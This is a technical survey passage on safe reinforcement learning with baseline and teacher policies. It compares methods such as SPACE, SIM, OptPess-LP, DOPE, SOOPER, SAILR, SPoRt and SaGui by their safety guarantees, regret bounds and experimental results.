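Later benchmarks have tended to leave out SPACE. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both compare a new algorithm with PCPO, but not with SPACE. Both use OmniSafe, a shared library of safe-learning algorithms, and test agents that learn without a baseline policy, so SPACE would have nothing to project towards. The best evidence for SPACE therefore still comes from the researchers who designed it.

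Those later studies give some indication of how strong SPACE's rivals were. The new method in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* beat PCPO on both reward and safety in a hopping-robot task. On an ant task, both methods were safe, but PCPO earned less reward. SPACE was not compared with any primal-dual method, although these are simple and often do well. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of current methods, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, which is a primal-dual method, stayed within the cost limit in the largest share of environments. It was also the only method to meet every limit on the two harder levels.

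A better learning algorithm may also prevent more violations than a baseline does. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that its method, which uses no baseline policy, had 100 to 1,000 times fewer cumulative violations than rival methods for the same reward. Its learner reuses old data, while the rivals in that comparison learn only from the current policy's data. The tasks differ from SPACE's, so the factors of 1,000 and 10 are not directly comparable. It would still be useful to know whether a baseline adds much to a learner that already uses its data well.

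### Correcting an unsafe policy

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Correction from Baseline*, observe that a safe robot often moves much like an unsafe one, except in a few dangerous situations, so they use two agents. The baseline agent maximises reward and ignores safety. The safe agent stays as close as possible to the baseline agent's actions while keeping the expected share of unsafe steps below a limit, and has no reward objective of its own.

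The two-action car's cost limit allows fast driving on at most 30% of laps. The unsafe baseline drives fast on 80% of laps, and the closest allowed policy does so on 30%, which is also the best allowed policy. With a cautious baseline that drives fast on 5% of laps, the safe agent would stay at 5% permanently. Choosing the closest allowed policy therefore suits baselines that are good at the task but unsafe. Even then, the closest safe policy isn't always the best. If the baseline drives straight through an obstacle, the closest safe path may pass right beside it when a different route would be faster.

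In the first test, both agents learned from scratch to run a simulated ant down a track, with limits on its speed and position. At least 95% of steps had to be safe, so an episode of 500 steps could include up to 25 unsafe ones.

| | Two agents | CPO | PPO with multiplier | TRPO with multiplier | SAC with multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward after 1 million steps | 898 | 550 | 571 | 546 | 330 |
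| Reward at convergence | 898 | 915 | 944 | 918 | 450 |
| Cost at convergence | 1.77 | 2.65 | 2.71 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Steps needed, in millions | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

The two agents needed 12 to 20 times fewer steps but ended with up to 5% less reward than three of the four comparison algorithms. CPO, PPO and TRPO discard their data after each update. This explains only part of the gap in speed, because SAC reuses its data, as the two agents do, and still took 12 times as many steps.

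The second test did start from an existing unsafe policy. A robot arm had to push a cube to a target without touching an obstacle in the way. The baseline could push the cube but ignored the obstacle. The corrected policy succeeded in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 50% for the baseline with a safety filter and below 30% for CPO, even after CPO had copied the baseline. The earlier safe-learning methods never completed the task when they started from scratch. Zhang and colleagues used only three random seeds, but the gaps are large enough to make this the strongest result here in favour of starting from an unsafe baseline.

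The training was not safe. At each step, the algorithm picks one of the two agents at random to act, and the ant's baseline agent eventually broke the rules at almost every step. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aim to learn "safety" rather than to learn "safely". Training with this method therefore needs a simulator or some other protection.

### Keeping the good episodes

An unsafe policy usually has some safe episodes. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, sort episodes by their totals. An episode is good if its reward is high and its cost is within the limit, and bad if its reward is low or its cost is over the limit. Their algorithm, SIM, trains a classifier to recognise behaviour from the bad episodes, and trains the policy to be as unlike that behaviour as possible while resembling the good episodes. It then runs the new policy,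 sorts the new episodes and repeats. (The paper's formula for the policy update has its sign reversed and would reward bad behaviour, so anyone implementing it should check the code.)

Hoang and colleagues prove that if a policy could reproduce only the episodes within the cost limit, its average cost would also be within the limit, however unsafe the original policy was. But such a policy may not exist. For example, a driver who runs a red light at an empty crossing has a fast episode with no cost, but a policy that copies this can't guarantee that the crossing will be empty. The bad episodes help because they include the times when running the light went wrong. In tests on two tasks, SIM did worse when it learned from only the good or only the bad episodes.

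Sorting whole episodes is also stricter than the original constraint. For example, in the car race with a limit of 5 brakings, the best policy took the fast line (8 brakings) on a quarter of laps and the slow line (4 brakings) on the rest, for an average of 55 tiles. SIM would label every fast lap bad, leaving only the slow line and its 50 tiles. However, single episodes are more likely to stay within the limit.

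Hoang and colleagues deliberately started from a policy that was too unsafe. They trained it with a cost limit of 28, because a looser limit makes high-reward episodes easier to discover, and then held SIM to a limit of 18. On six simulated navigation tasks, with six seeds each, SIM had the highest reward of the methods that stayed safe. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, which had produced the starting policy, came second overall.

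The quality of the starting policy mattered. In two of the tasks, the starting policies had been trained for 10, 20 or 30 million steps. In the task where a car has to reach the right button, these policies had rewards of 5.3, 8.9 and 14.4. SIM beat PPO with a multiplier from all three starting points, but did best from the policy with the most training. When SIM started from random policies in another task, one run in six failed to reach a high reward because it had too few good episodes to imitate. That run succeeded when episodes were judged against the current average instead of a fixed standard. But where the policy can reach the fixed standard, using the current average gives worse results. SIM also can't work where the limit is so strict that the starting policy almost never meets it.

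In another test on two tasks, SIM started from a policy trained without regard for safety and received only a label for whether each episode had broken the limit. It still learned safe policies with competitive rewards.

### When an unsafe baseline helps

An unsafe baseline is most useful when the task is hard to learn and the unsafe behaviour is easy to separate from the skill. In the robot arm task, for example, learning to push a cube to a target by trial and error takes a long time, but going round an obstacle requires only a modest change to the path. SIM depends on a similar separation, since some of the baseline's episodes must already combine a high reward with an acceptable cost. If speed produces both the reward and the danger, less of the baseline's behaviour is worth keeping. The agent must also be able to leave the baseline, which the agents with fixed penalties in the car race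 failed to do.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) tested a method that adds a learned correction to a safe controller's actions. The method worked well on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but in more complex ones a mismatch between the safe controller and the task could bias and slow learning.

Nearly all the flawed baselines in these experiments came from algorithms that had a different cost limit, no limit or too little training, rather than from people. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) had to collect its own keyboard demonstrations for four tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used benchmark, because its researchers knew of no public human demonstrations. People may have flaws that a half-trained network doesn't, such as taking the same risky shortcut every time. A method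 that relies on finding some safe episodes among the unsafe ones would then have nothing to imitate.

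## What can be guaranteed when the baseline is known to be safe?

SPACE and the two-agent method of Zhang, Yan and colleagues can learn from an unsafe baseline, but both exceed the cost limit during training. To stay within the limit from the first episode, a learner needs a baseline that is already safe. Most proofs also require the baseline to be strictly safe, meaning its expected cost is below the limit by a known margin.

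The learner needs a margin between the baseline's average and the safety limit to try anything new. Suppose the limit is 5 brakings per episode, the baseline averages 4, and a new policy might average as many as 8. If the learner picks a policy at random before each episode, choosing the new one with probability ¼, the expected number of brakings is at most ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 8 = 5. It could run the new policy half the time if the baseline averaged 2 brakings, but never if the baseline averaged 5.

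Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse an algorithm called S-OPS that works this way. From the data so far, it calculates the highest plausible cost of the new policy. It then runs that policy with probability

d / (d + e),

where d is the baseline's margin and e is the amount by which the highest plausible cost exceeds the limit. The cost is within the limit "in every episode" only as an expected value before the coin toss. In the episodes where the new policy runs, the car may still average 8 brakings.

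### Zero violation in small problems

The first strong guarantees are for problems with so few states and actions that the learner can count how often it has tried each action in each state. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, proved that a learner that knows a strictly safe policy for such a problem can, with high probability, learn without violating the constraints. Its regret, the total reward it loses compared with always using the best allowed policy, grows only as √K over K episodes, so a hundred times as many episodes make the average loss per episode ten times smaller.

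Earlier algorithms had also achieved √K regret, but their total constraint violation could grow as √K. Some proofs even let safe episodes offset unsafe ones. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* that a learner can then alternate between policies above and below the limit and still have a total violation of zero. Liu and colleagues rule this out by requiring every policy's expected cost to be within the limit.

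Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, does the following before each episode:

1. It estimates the rewards, costs and transition probabilities from all the data so far. The margin of error for each action in each state shrinks with the square root of the number of times the learner has tried it.
2. It raises the cost estimates in proportion to these margins of error and keeps only the policies that still meet the limit.
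3. It raises the reward estimates as well, by a larger multiple of the margins of error, and runs whichever of the remaining policies now has the highest reward.

At first the margins of error are so wide that even the baseline appears to exceed the limit, so the algorithm runs the baseline until the baseline's cost plus the margin of error falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit.

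In the two-action car example, the learner becomes less pessimistic about cost as it gains experience. Suppose driving slowly has zero cost, while driving fast has an average cost of 0.5 per lap, which the learner doesn't know. With a limit of 0.3 on the average cost, the best allowed policy drives fast on 60% of laps. The learner knows only that the cost of a lap can't exceed 1, so at first it can drive fast on at most 30% of laps. After n fast laps, it adds a margin of error of 1.5/√n to the measured average, which gives about 99% confidence in a single estimate. If the measured average is 0.5, this sum is 0.65 after 100 fast laps, and the learner can drive fast on 46% of laps. After 10,000 fast laps, it can drive fast on 58%.

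Pessimism alone could stop the learner from exploring, because it assigns a high estimated cost to actions the learner has rarely tried. The learner would avoid a harmless action and never find out that it is harmless. Optimism about reward counteracts this. In OptPess-LP, the bonus added to the reward is 1 + 4H/d times the penalty added to the cost, where H is the number of steps per episode and d is the margin. With 10 steps, the bonus is 11 times the penalty for a margin of 4 and 101 times the penalty for a margin of 0.4.

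The same margin appears in the regret bound, which for large K is of order

(H³/d) √(S³AK),

with S states and A actions. To see where the 1/d comes from, suppose the best policy's raised cost exceeds the limit by e. The learner could still match a mixture that uses the baseline for a share e/(d + e) of episodes. That loses at most H × e/d of reward per episode on average. As the data accumulate, e shrinks, and its sum over K episodes grows as √K.

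### Less time on the baseline

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy et al., 2021) reports that OptPess-LP, when implemented, kept choosing the baseline for very long periods. The paper's own algorithm, also called DOPE, adds a second kind of optimism by planning with the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data, while still raising the costs enough to keep the real policy safe. This lowers the regret bound by a factor of √S.

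One test simulated a device that streams media from a wireless base station. The learner had to keep the playback buffer from running empty, but could use the fast service on an average of only 5 of the 10 steps in an episode. The baseline used it on an average of 1, so its margin was 4. With 21 states and 2 actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the theory limits the initial period on the baseline to about 46 million episodes for OptPess-LP and 550,000 for DOPE. These bounds are far too crude to predict running times, but the difference between them matches the experiments. Over 20 runs, neither algorithm exceeded the limit on fast service, and DOPE's regret was growing as √K by the end, while OptPess-LP was still losing reward at a constant rate. Less cautious baselines reduced DOPE's regret, but not dramatically.

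Yu and colleagues developed DOPE+, an algorithm whose bound grows more slowly with episode length H. Earlier proofs assumed that an error in the transition probabilities could affect the whole remaining reward or cost. DOPE+ uses the variance of those totals instead, which lowers the H³ in the bound to H^2.5. If the margin is a fixed fraction of the episode length, the bound becomes H^1.5 × S√(AK). No algorithm can achieve a bound better than H^1.5 × √(SAK), so the remaining gap is a factor of √S, or about 4.6 in the streaming problem.

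*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) proves a similar result for problems with too many states to count. It uses linear function approximation, which describes each state and action with a limited number of features. The learner switches between the safe policy and its own policies. The regret still grows as √K, but the bound depends on the number of features instead of the number of states.

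A baseline's margin may also be much smaller than the largest margin any policy could achieve, which Zuo and Stradi call ρ. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a safer baseline. It uses the original one to stay within the limit during the search, and it finds a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2 in roughly 1/(dρ) episodes. It then learns the task with the new baseline. Over T episodes, the regret is of order

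√T/ρ + 1/(dρ),

instead of √T/d for S-OPS. Suppose the original margin is 0.01, the largest possible margin is 0.5, and the learner has a million episodes. Ignoring other factors, the bound falls from 100,000 to 2,200. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this dependence, apart from logarithmic factors. The result holds even if the rewards change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, as long as the costs and the environment keep following the same probabilities.

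### What is lost without a known safe policy

Liu and colleagues also studied a learner that knows the cost of a strictly safe policy but not the policy itself. This learner can't avoid violations at the start. Their second algorithm uses a Lagrange multiplier and tightens the cost limit in episode k by an amount roughly proportional to 1/√k. This temporary tightening makes up for early violations. Regret still grows as √K, and the total violation stays below a constant however long training continues.

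That constant can be very large because it contains the factor H⁵S³A/d², which alone is about 116 million for the streaming problem. The total also lets later safe episodes offset earlier unsafe ones, which doesn't help if the early ones damage a robot. A more recent algorithm, CV-OPS, has a constant bound that doesn't allow this offsetting, but it also breaks the limit while it searches for a safe baseline.

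Sometimes the limit itself is unknown, as with traffic rules in a foreign country or the safe dose of a new drug. In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, Zuo and He (2025) let the learner estimate the limit from noisy observations, with no safe policy to fall back on. Their bounds on regret and total violation both grow as √T, so the average violation per episode goes to zero, but the total is not guaranteed to stay below any fixed level.

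### Falling back on the baseline

Counting visits doesn't work for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. Wendl and colleagues designed SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL) for such tasks. Before each of the learner's actions, SOOPER checks whether the baseline could still finish the episode within the cost limit afterwards. If that is in doubt, the baseline takes over.

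SOOPER learns a model that predicts the next state and how uncertain that prediction is. Before each action, it adds up

cost so far + γ^t × Q(s, a).

Q is a pessimistic forecast of the cost if the learner takes action a now and the baseline controls everything afterwards. SOOPER makes the forecast pessimistic by adding a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. If the sum is below the limit, the learner's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the baseline chooses the action.

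In the car race, for example, suppose the limit is 5 brakings, without discounting, and the car has already braked twice. If the learner proposes to enter a bend at moderate speed and the forecast from there is 2.4 more brakings, the total is 4.4, so the learner may proceed. If it proposes to enter at full speed and the forecast is 3.2, the total is 5.2, so the baseline takes over.

This rule lets the learner reach states the baseline would never visit, as long as the baseline can then leave them within the remaining budget. Because the sum includes the actual cost so far, the learner has more freedom when the early part of an episode happens to incur less cost. But the forecast is an average, so an episode can still exceed the limit after the switch.

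### Training in episodes that end at the switch

The learner improves its policy inside the learned model, where crashes do no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the safety rule would switch to the baseline. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of the reward the baseline would have collected from that point on.

Suppose the baseline would collect another 20 tiles after the switch, while the learner could avoid the switch and collect 30 by taking a slightly slower line through the bend. The learner is then better off with the slower line. If the baseline would collect 40, the learner has no reason to avoid the switch. So the learner gradually takes over the parts of the task where it can do better than the baseline, without a schedule for reducing the baseline's influence.

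This also turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy. Because the safety rule enforces the limit, SOOPER needs no Lagrange multiplier and avoids the oscillations that multipliers can cause.

SOOPER also gives the learner a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Visiting these states can be worthwhile even if they offer little reward, because better predictions make the cost forecast less pessimistic and allow policies that the safety rule would previously have interrupted. Earlier methods often explored for this purpose before learning the task, and they could perform very poorly while exploring.

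### What the proofs assume

The first theorem about SOOPER states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is within the limit in every training episode. It relies on several assumptions:

- The random disturbances follow a normal distribution.
- The dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly, and the designer knows limits on how abruptly they can change.
- The true dynamics always lie within the model's stated range of uncertainty.
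- The baseline meets the cost limit under every model that is plausible at the start. Its expected future cost is also no higher than the best allowed policy's in any state.

The last condition is stronger than ordinary safety. A baseline might drive safely from the start line but cope badly with a fast bend that only the best policy enters. The safety rule would then interrupt the best policy even with a perfect model, because the baseline couldn't take over at the bend and stay within the limit.

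The uncertainty penalty in the proof can be enormous. It multiplies the model's uncertainty by

C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) × β/σ,

where C is at least the highest cost per step, n is the number of state dimensions, σ is the spread of the random disturbances and β sets the width of the uncertainty range. Take C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, σ = 0.1 and β = 2. The multiplier is then 5,940, so an uncertainty of only 0.001 adds about 6 to the forecast cost at every step. In a task with a limit of 5, the baseline would never hand over control.

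The second theorem limits regret over N episodes to the order of Γ^3.5 × √N, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. For very smooth dynamics, Γ grows slowly and the average regret per episode goes to zero. If Γ grows faster than about the seventh root of N, the bound grows faster than N and guarantees nothing about performance. Unlike earlier theorems, this one covers reward during training as well as at the end.

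Vignola and colleagues, several of whom also worked on SOOPER, argue that this kind of method is too conservative and needs carefully tuned exploration bonuses. Their alternative samples many possible models of the dynamics and requires the policy to meet a slightly stricter limit in each. It replaces the exploration bonus with a requirement to collect a minimum amount of information, so the learner explores only when the most rewarding policy would collect too little.

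Vignola and colleagues' proof requires at least one of the sampled models to be close to the true system, which can take a very large number of samples. For 95% confidence and plausible values of the other quantities in their formula (B = 1 and φ = 2), a system with four state dimensions needs about 66,000 models, and one with eight needs 1.5 billion. They report that far fewer work in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

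### SOOPER in simulation and on a real car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated control tasks. They trained the baselines under slightly wrong dynamics to imitate the gap between a simulator and the real world. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did. The costs were averages over 128 episodes, so they don't show how bad the worst episodes were. SOOPER also worked with camera images instead of exact positions, and with a baseline trained only on 2 million recorded steps.

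The most convincing test used a remote-controlled race car that made 60 control decisions per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, despite delays in the steering and the position measurements. The baseline came from a physics simulator, and the learner then trained on the real car. The average cost over five training runs stayed within the limit throughout, and the final reward was about double the baseline's.

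The working version uses a group of neural networks and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions disagree. The theorem requires the uncertainty estimate to always cover the true dynamics, and nothing guarantees that this one does. The race car results are therefore good evidence that the method can work on hardware, but they don't confirm its theoretical guarantee.

### How SAILR differs

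The idea of ending the learner's episode when the baseline takes over predates SOOPER. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) used it in their SAILR algorithm, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. SAILR aims to keep the probability of failure low in tasks with permanent failures, such as a two-legged robot falling over.

SAILR compares the learner's proposed action with the baseline's action in the same state. It estimates the probability of eventual failure after each action, assuming the baseline takes over afterwards. If the learner's action is riskier by more than a threshold η, the baseline intervenes. For the learner, the episode ends there with a reward of −1.

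Because the rule compares the two actions, it doesn't intervene when switching to the baseline would barely reduce the risk. Suppose a robot is already slipping, and the baseline would fall with a probability of 30%. With η at 1%, the learner may try an action that leads to a fall with a probability of 30.5%. A rule that intervened whenever the risk exceeded 5% would put the baseline in control here, although this would reduce the risk by only half a percentage point.

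If η is zero and the risk estimates are exact, the learner with interventions is at least as safe as the baseline. With a positive threshold, small increases in risk can add up. The guarantee allows an extra failure probability of

η / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, a threshold η of 1% allows up to 100 percentage points of extra risk. To limit the extra risk to at most 1 percentage point, η must be at most 0.01%. Errors in the risk estimates have the same effect as a higher threshold.

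SAILR also has a guarantee for the final policy running without the baseline, which is useful when the baseline needs equipment or computing power that is available only during training. This guarantee holds only if the learner finds a nearly optimal policy for the modified task, where interventions are penalized so heavily that the best policy never triggers one. SOOPER's guarantee covers only the learner and baseline together, so the switch between them has to stay in place.

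The disadvantage is that the rule may forbid the best policy. SAILR's reward can fall short by up to

2P / (1 − γ),

where P is the probability that the rule would interrupt the best policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ). A P of 1% therefore allows a loss of 2% of that total, while a P of 50% leaves the bound with nothing to guarantee. Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR's theory gives no conditions under which P shrinks during training. In SOOPER, interruptions of the best policy become rarer as the model improves. SAILR can update its risk estimates with new data too, but the proof doesn't show that this is enough.

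Wagener and colleagues found that SAILR had far fewer unsafe training episodes than standard constrained methods on simulated robot tasks. SAILR used PPO, which has no constraint of its own.

### Staying near the baseline

A learner can also use a safe baseline without any model or risk forecast by staying close to it. *SPoRt* does this by capping the new policy's probability of each action, in every state, at α times the baseline's probability. This gives the earlier bound that the new policy fails over T steps with probability at most ε × α^T, where ε is the bound on the baseline's failure probability.

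The proof starts from the probability of a trajectory, which is the product of its action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies. Each of the T action probabilities is at most α times as high under the new policy, so every trajectory is at most α^T times as likely as under the baseline. Adding up the trajectories that end in failure gives the bound, which limits the probability of failure in a single episode rather than the expected cost.

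To find ε, the highest plausible probability that the baseline fails, the researchers ran the baseline about 10,000 times and counted the failures. If none of N runs fails, ε satisfies (1 − ε)^N = β, where β is the accepted chance of being wrong. They set β to one in 10 million and allowed for the failures that occurred, which gave an ε of 0.009. By their formula, an ε of 0.009 corresponds to about 45 failures, so ε is about twice the observed failure rate.

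The task was to steer a simulated robot to a goal without touching a hazard. The baseline took about 14 steps on average, and the researchers limited episodes to 21. With α = 1.12, the bound is

0.009 × 1.12^21 ≈ 0.097,

or roughly one failure in ten episodes. At α = 1.25 it is already 0.98, so the guarantee is practically useless.

Even α = 1.12 allows only small changes. If the baseline drives fast with probability 5%, the new policy can do so with probability at most 5.6%. For a one-dimensional steering action drawn from a normal distribution, the new policy can move the average by only about 0.11 of the baseline's standard deviation, and it must also have a smaller spread. In the tests, episodes at α = 1.12 were 2.1% shorter than the baseline's.

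The actual risk was much lower than the guaranteed bound. A new bound, calculated from 1,000 test runs at each setting, stayed near 0.025 for α between 1 and 1.25. It was this high even at α = 1, where the new policy is the baseline itself, largely because 1,000 runs provide less evidence than 10,000. At the same confidence level, 1,000 runs with no failures would still give a bound of 0.016.

Much larger values of α gave larger gains but no advance guarantee. At α = 100, a policy trained without regard for the hazard shortened episodes by 19.3% but had many more failures. A policy trained under the restriction from the start shortened them by 14.3%, and its test bound was still about 0.025. The second policy's safety is encouraging, but the researchers could establish it only by running the policy.

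### How risk grows with episode length

The factor α^T makes this approach unsuitable for long episodes. The table shows how close the new policy must stay to a baseline with an ε of 0.009 if the designer accepts a failure bound of 10%.

| Steps per episode | Largest α | Highest probability for an action the baseline takes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1.12 | 0.561 |
| 100 | 1.024 | 0.512 |
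| 1,000 | 1.0024 | 0.5012 |

The researchers kept T low in two ways. They made the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual and, after training the baseline, cut the maximum episode length from 100 steps to 21. Neither is always possible. For example, a race car that makes 60 decisions per second reaches 21 steps in about a third of a second.

The bound grows so fast because it allows for the worst case, in which every small change makes failure more likely. SPoRt does not distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones, so a harmless change of speed on an empty road counts as much towards the bound as a swerve towards an obstacle. SAILR estimates the danger of each action, so the extra risk in its bound grows in proportion to the effective length of the task, 1/(1 − γ), instead of exponentially. But SAILR's bound depends on the quality of those estimates, whereas SPoRt's requires only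 the two policies' action probabilities and the baseline's failure rate.

### What each method needs to know

| Method | Needed in advance | Guarantee | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP and DOPE | A strictly safe policy and its expected cost; a small number of states | Expected cost within the limit in every training episode, with high probability | Many episodes on the baseline alone |
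| SOOPER | A baseline that is safe under all plausible models; limits on how abruptly the dynamics change | The same, also for continuous states | Forecasts may be too pessimistic |
| SAILR | Which states are unsafe; estimates of the baseline's risk after each action | Failure probability close to the baseline's, during and after training | May rule out the best policy |
| SPoRt | The baseline's action probabilities and an upper bound on its failure probability | At most ε × α^T failures per episode on average | Allows very little change in long episodes |

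SOOPER looks like the best choice for a robot with a reasonably accurate simulator, since it allows large improvements and has worked on real hardware. SPoRt suits short tasks where nobody can model the environment but the baseline has a long record of use. OptPess-LP and DOPE have the clearest guarantees, though few practical problems are small enough for them.

All of these methods depend on evidence that the baseline is safe, which can be hard to collect. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than one episode in a million takes about 3 million episodes without a failure. A simulator can provide that many, but they count as evidence only if the simulator's differences from the real world are small enough or the designer can put a reliable limit on them. Such evidence is even harder to get for a human teacher, whose behaviour may change from day to day.

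## When should a teacher intervene, and how should its influence end?

Researchers call a baseline a teacher when it is present during training and can respond to any situation the learner, or student, gets into. The teacher may be a trained network, a hand-written controller or a person. It can act in the student's place, such as by taking over the steering of a car. It can pull the student's policy towards its own, as with a KL penalty. Or it can change the student's value estimates, for example through a small extra reward for actions the teacher would have chosen.

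With any of these, too much help limits the student to the teacher's level, and too little lets the student make its most dangerous mistakes early on. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, illustrate the limit with a cautious teacher that stays behind a slow car. If the teacher takes control whenever the student pulls out, the student never completes an overtaking manoeuvre and never learns that overtaking earns more reward.

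### Acting, pulling and shaping compared

Daoudi, Robu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides*, tried all three kinds of help with teachers that are reliable only in a known part of the state space. For example, an emergency procedure may be able to push a cart back from the end of its track but not balance a pole on the cart. The designer specifies how much confidence to place in the teacher in each state, and the teacher has influence only where that confidence is high.

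Giving the student extra rewards for resembling the guide worked badly in the three tasks where the researchers tried it. The table compares the other methods over six tasks, with five runs each. A score of 1 means the student earned the best observed return from the start of training.

| Method | Half-trained guide shows the way (3 tasks) | Emergency procedure prevents accidents (3 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
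| No guide | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Guide acts wherever it is reliable | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Student's policy is pulled towards the guide | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Guide acts, student adds a limited correction | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Pulling the student's policy toward the guide's helped the student learn but did little to prevent accidents, each of which reduced the reward by 1,000. A stronger pull wasn't safer either, since in the cart task a weight of 0.5 kept the student on the track but weights of 1, 2 and 5 did not. In tasks where the guide showed the student where to go, the result depended heavily on the initial weight and how fast it shrank, and under some schedules the student did worse than with no guide. Daoudi and colleagues know of no way to choose a good schedule in advance.

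Their own method is the last one in the table. Where the guide is reliable, the action is

guide's action + k × correction,

where the student learns the correction, which can't exceed a bound Φ. In the accident tasks, k rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the student starts with exactly the guide's behaviour. The cart's track ends 1.9 units from the centre, but the emergency procedure pushes at full force as soon as the cart is 0.2 units away. If the guide simply takes over, the student has control only in about the middle tenth of the track. With the correction, it can learn to soften the push. A small Φ kept the student out of danger throughout these tests, but it also limits how much the student can improve on a bad guide.

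### Judging actions or outcomes

The overtaking problem arises because the teacher objects to any action unlike its own. EGPO, the method of Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, uses a rule of this kind and assumes that the expert performs well. Xue and colleagues drop that assumption. In their algorithm, TS2C, the teacher takes over only if

V_T(s) − average of Q_T(s, a) over the student's actions > ε.

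V_T is the reward the teacher would collect from state s onwards. Q_T is the reward if the student acts once and the teacher drives from then on. SAILR makes the same comparison, but with the probability of failure instead of reward. Pulling out to overtake loses little reward if the teacher can pull back in, so the student may continue. The rule allows the manoeuvre as long as no single step has a much lower Q_T than the teacher's choice. Q_T doesn't measure the benefit of overtaking, because it assumes that the teacher takes over after one step.

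As in SAILR, small losses can add up, so the teacher and student together may earn up to ε/(1 − γ) less than the teacher alone. For safety, TS2C deducts η units of reward for each unit of cost. The resulting bound on training cost includes the term

(reward of teacher and student together − reward of teacher alone) / η,

so it loosens as the student improves on the teacher. With η = 10, 50 extra units of reward allow 5 extra crashes.

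In a driving simulator with 100 training scenes and 50 unseen test scenes, TS2C's students reached similar performance with good, mediocre and poor teachers, all within 200,000 steps. EGPO's students stayed close to the level of the mediocre and poor teachers, and had more crashes and lane departures during training. The results average only four runs. TS2C needs a reward signal and enough of the teacher's data to estimate Q_T. When its value networks' estimates differ too much, the teacher takes over as a precaution.

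### A guide that doesn't know the task

SaGui, short for "safe guide", uses a teacher that has learned to avoid danger but not to do the task. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, proceed as follows. (Qisong Yang, who led this work, is not the Yang of SPACE.)

1. The guide learns in a laboratory or simulator where violations do no harm. It has a cost limit but no task reward. To encourage it to explore, it earns a reward for the distance it moves at each step.
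2. The student then starts the real task. It controls each episode until the first unsafe step, after which the guide takes over until the end of the episode.
3. The student learns from its own steps and the guide's. Its reward at each step is r + λ log π_guide(a|s), plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied. The logarithm is close to zero for actions the guide would probably take and very negative for actions it would almost never take.
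4. The weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the student's cost limit, so the guide's pull weakens as the student becomes safer.

The pull toward the teacher doesn't need a preset schedule, and it can return if the student becomes unsafe again, whereas SPACE's distance limit can only grow.

The two-action car shows how the rule works. If λ is the weight on both the cost and the KL divergence from the guide, then

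logit p = logit p_guide + (1 − λ)/λ.

With a cautious guide that drives fast on 5% of laps, λ settles at 0.32 and the student drives fast on 30% of laps, the most the cost limit allows. The guide still has some influence, but it no longer keeps the student from reaching that limit, whereas a fixed distance weight of 1 did.

The rule fails with an unsafe guide that drives fast on 80% of laps. A higher λ penalises fast driving more, but it also pulls the student harder towards the guide's behaviour. Because (1 − λ)/λ stays above −1 however high λ gets, the student never drives fast on fewer than about 60% of laps, twice the limit. SaGui therefore needs a guide that is already safe.

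The researchers prove that a guide that is safe in the laboratory remains safe in the real task if the real cost limit is no stricter and the hazards work in the same way. They formally assume something stronger, that any two situations that look alike to the guide, which can't see the goal, have the same future cost under every policy. This is false for a student that heads for the goal, because the hazards on its route depend on where the goal is. But the proof needs the assumption only for policies that ignore the goal, such as the guide's.

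### SaGui's results

Yang, Simão and colleagues tested SaGui on three simulated navigation tasks, with ten runs each. The tasks allowed an average of 5, 8 and 25 unsafe steps per episode of up to 1,000 steps. Only SaGui and EGPO stayed within these limits throughout training. EGPO's student was still unsafe when it acted alone, even though its expert had been trained on the task itself. SaGui's student became safe in all three tasks.

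The team also tried reducing the guide's share of control at a constant rate, but this failed to keep training safe in the two harder tasks. In the easiest task, they varied the weight on imitation instead. A fixed weight and a steadily shrinking one were as safe as λ, but the student learned more slowly. Training was safe when the guide chose every action, but the student never learned a safe policy that also did the task well. A student that chose every action itself ended up with a good policy but exceeded the limit early in training.

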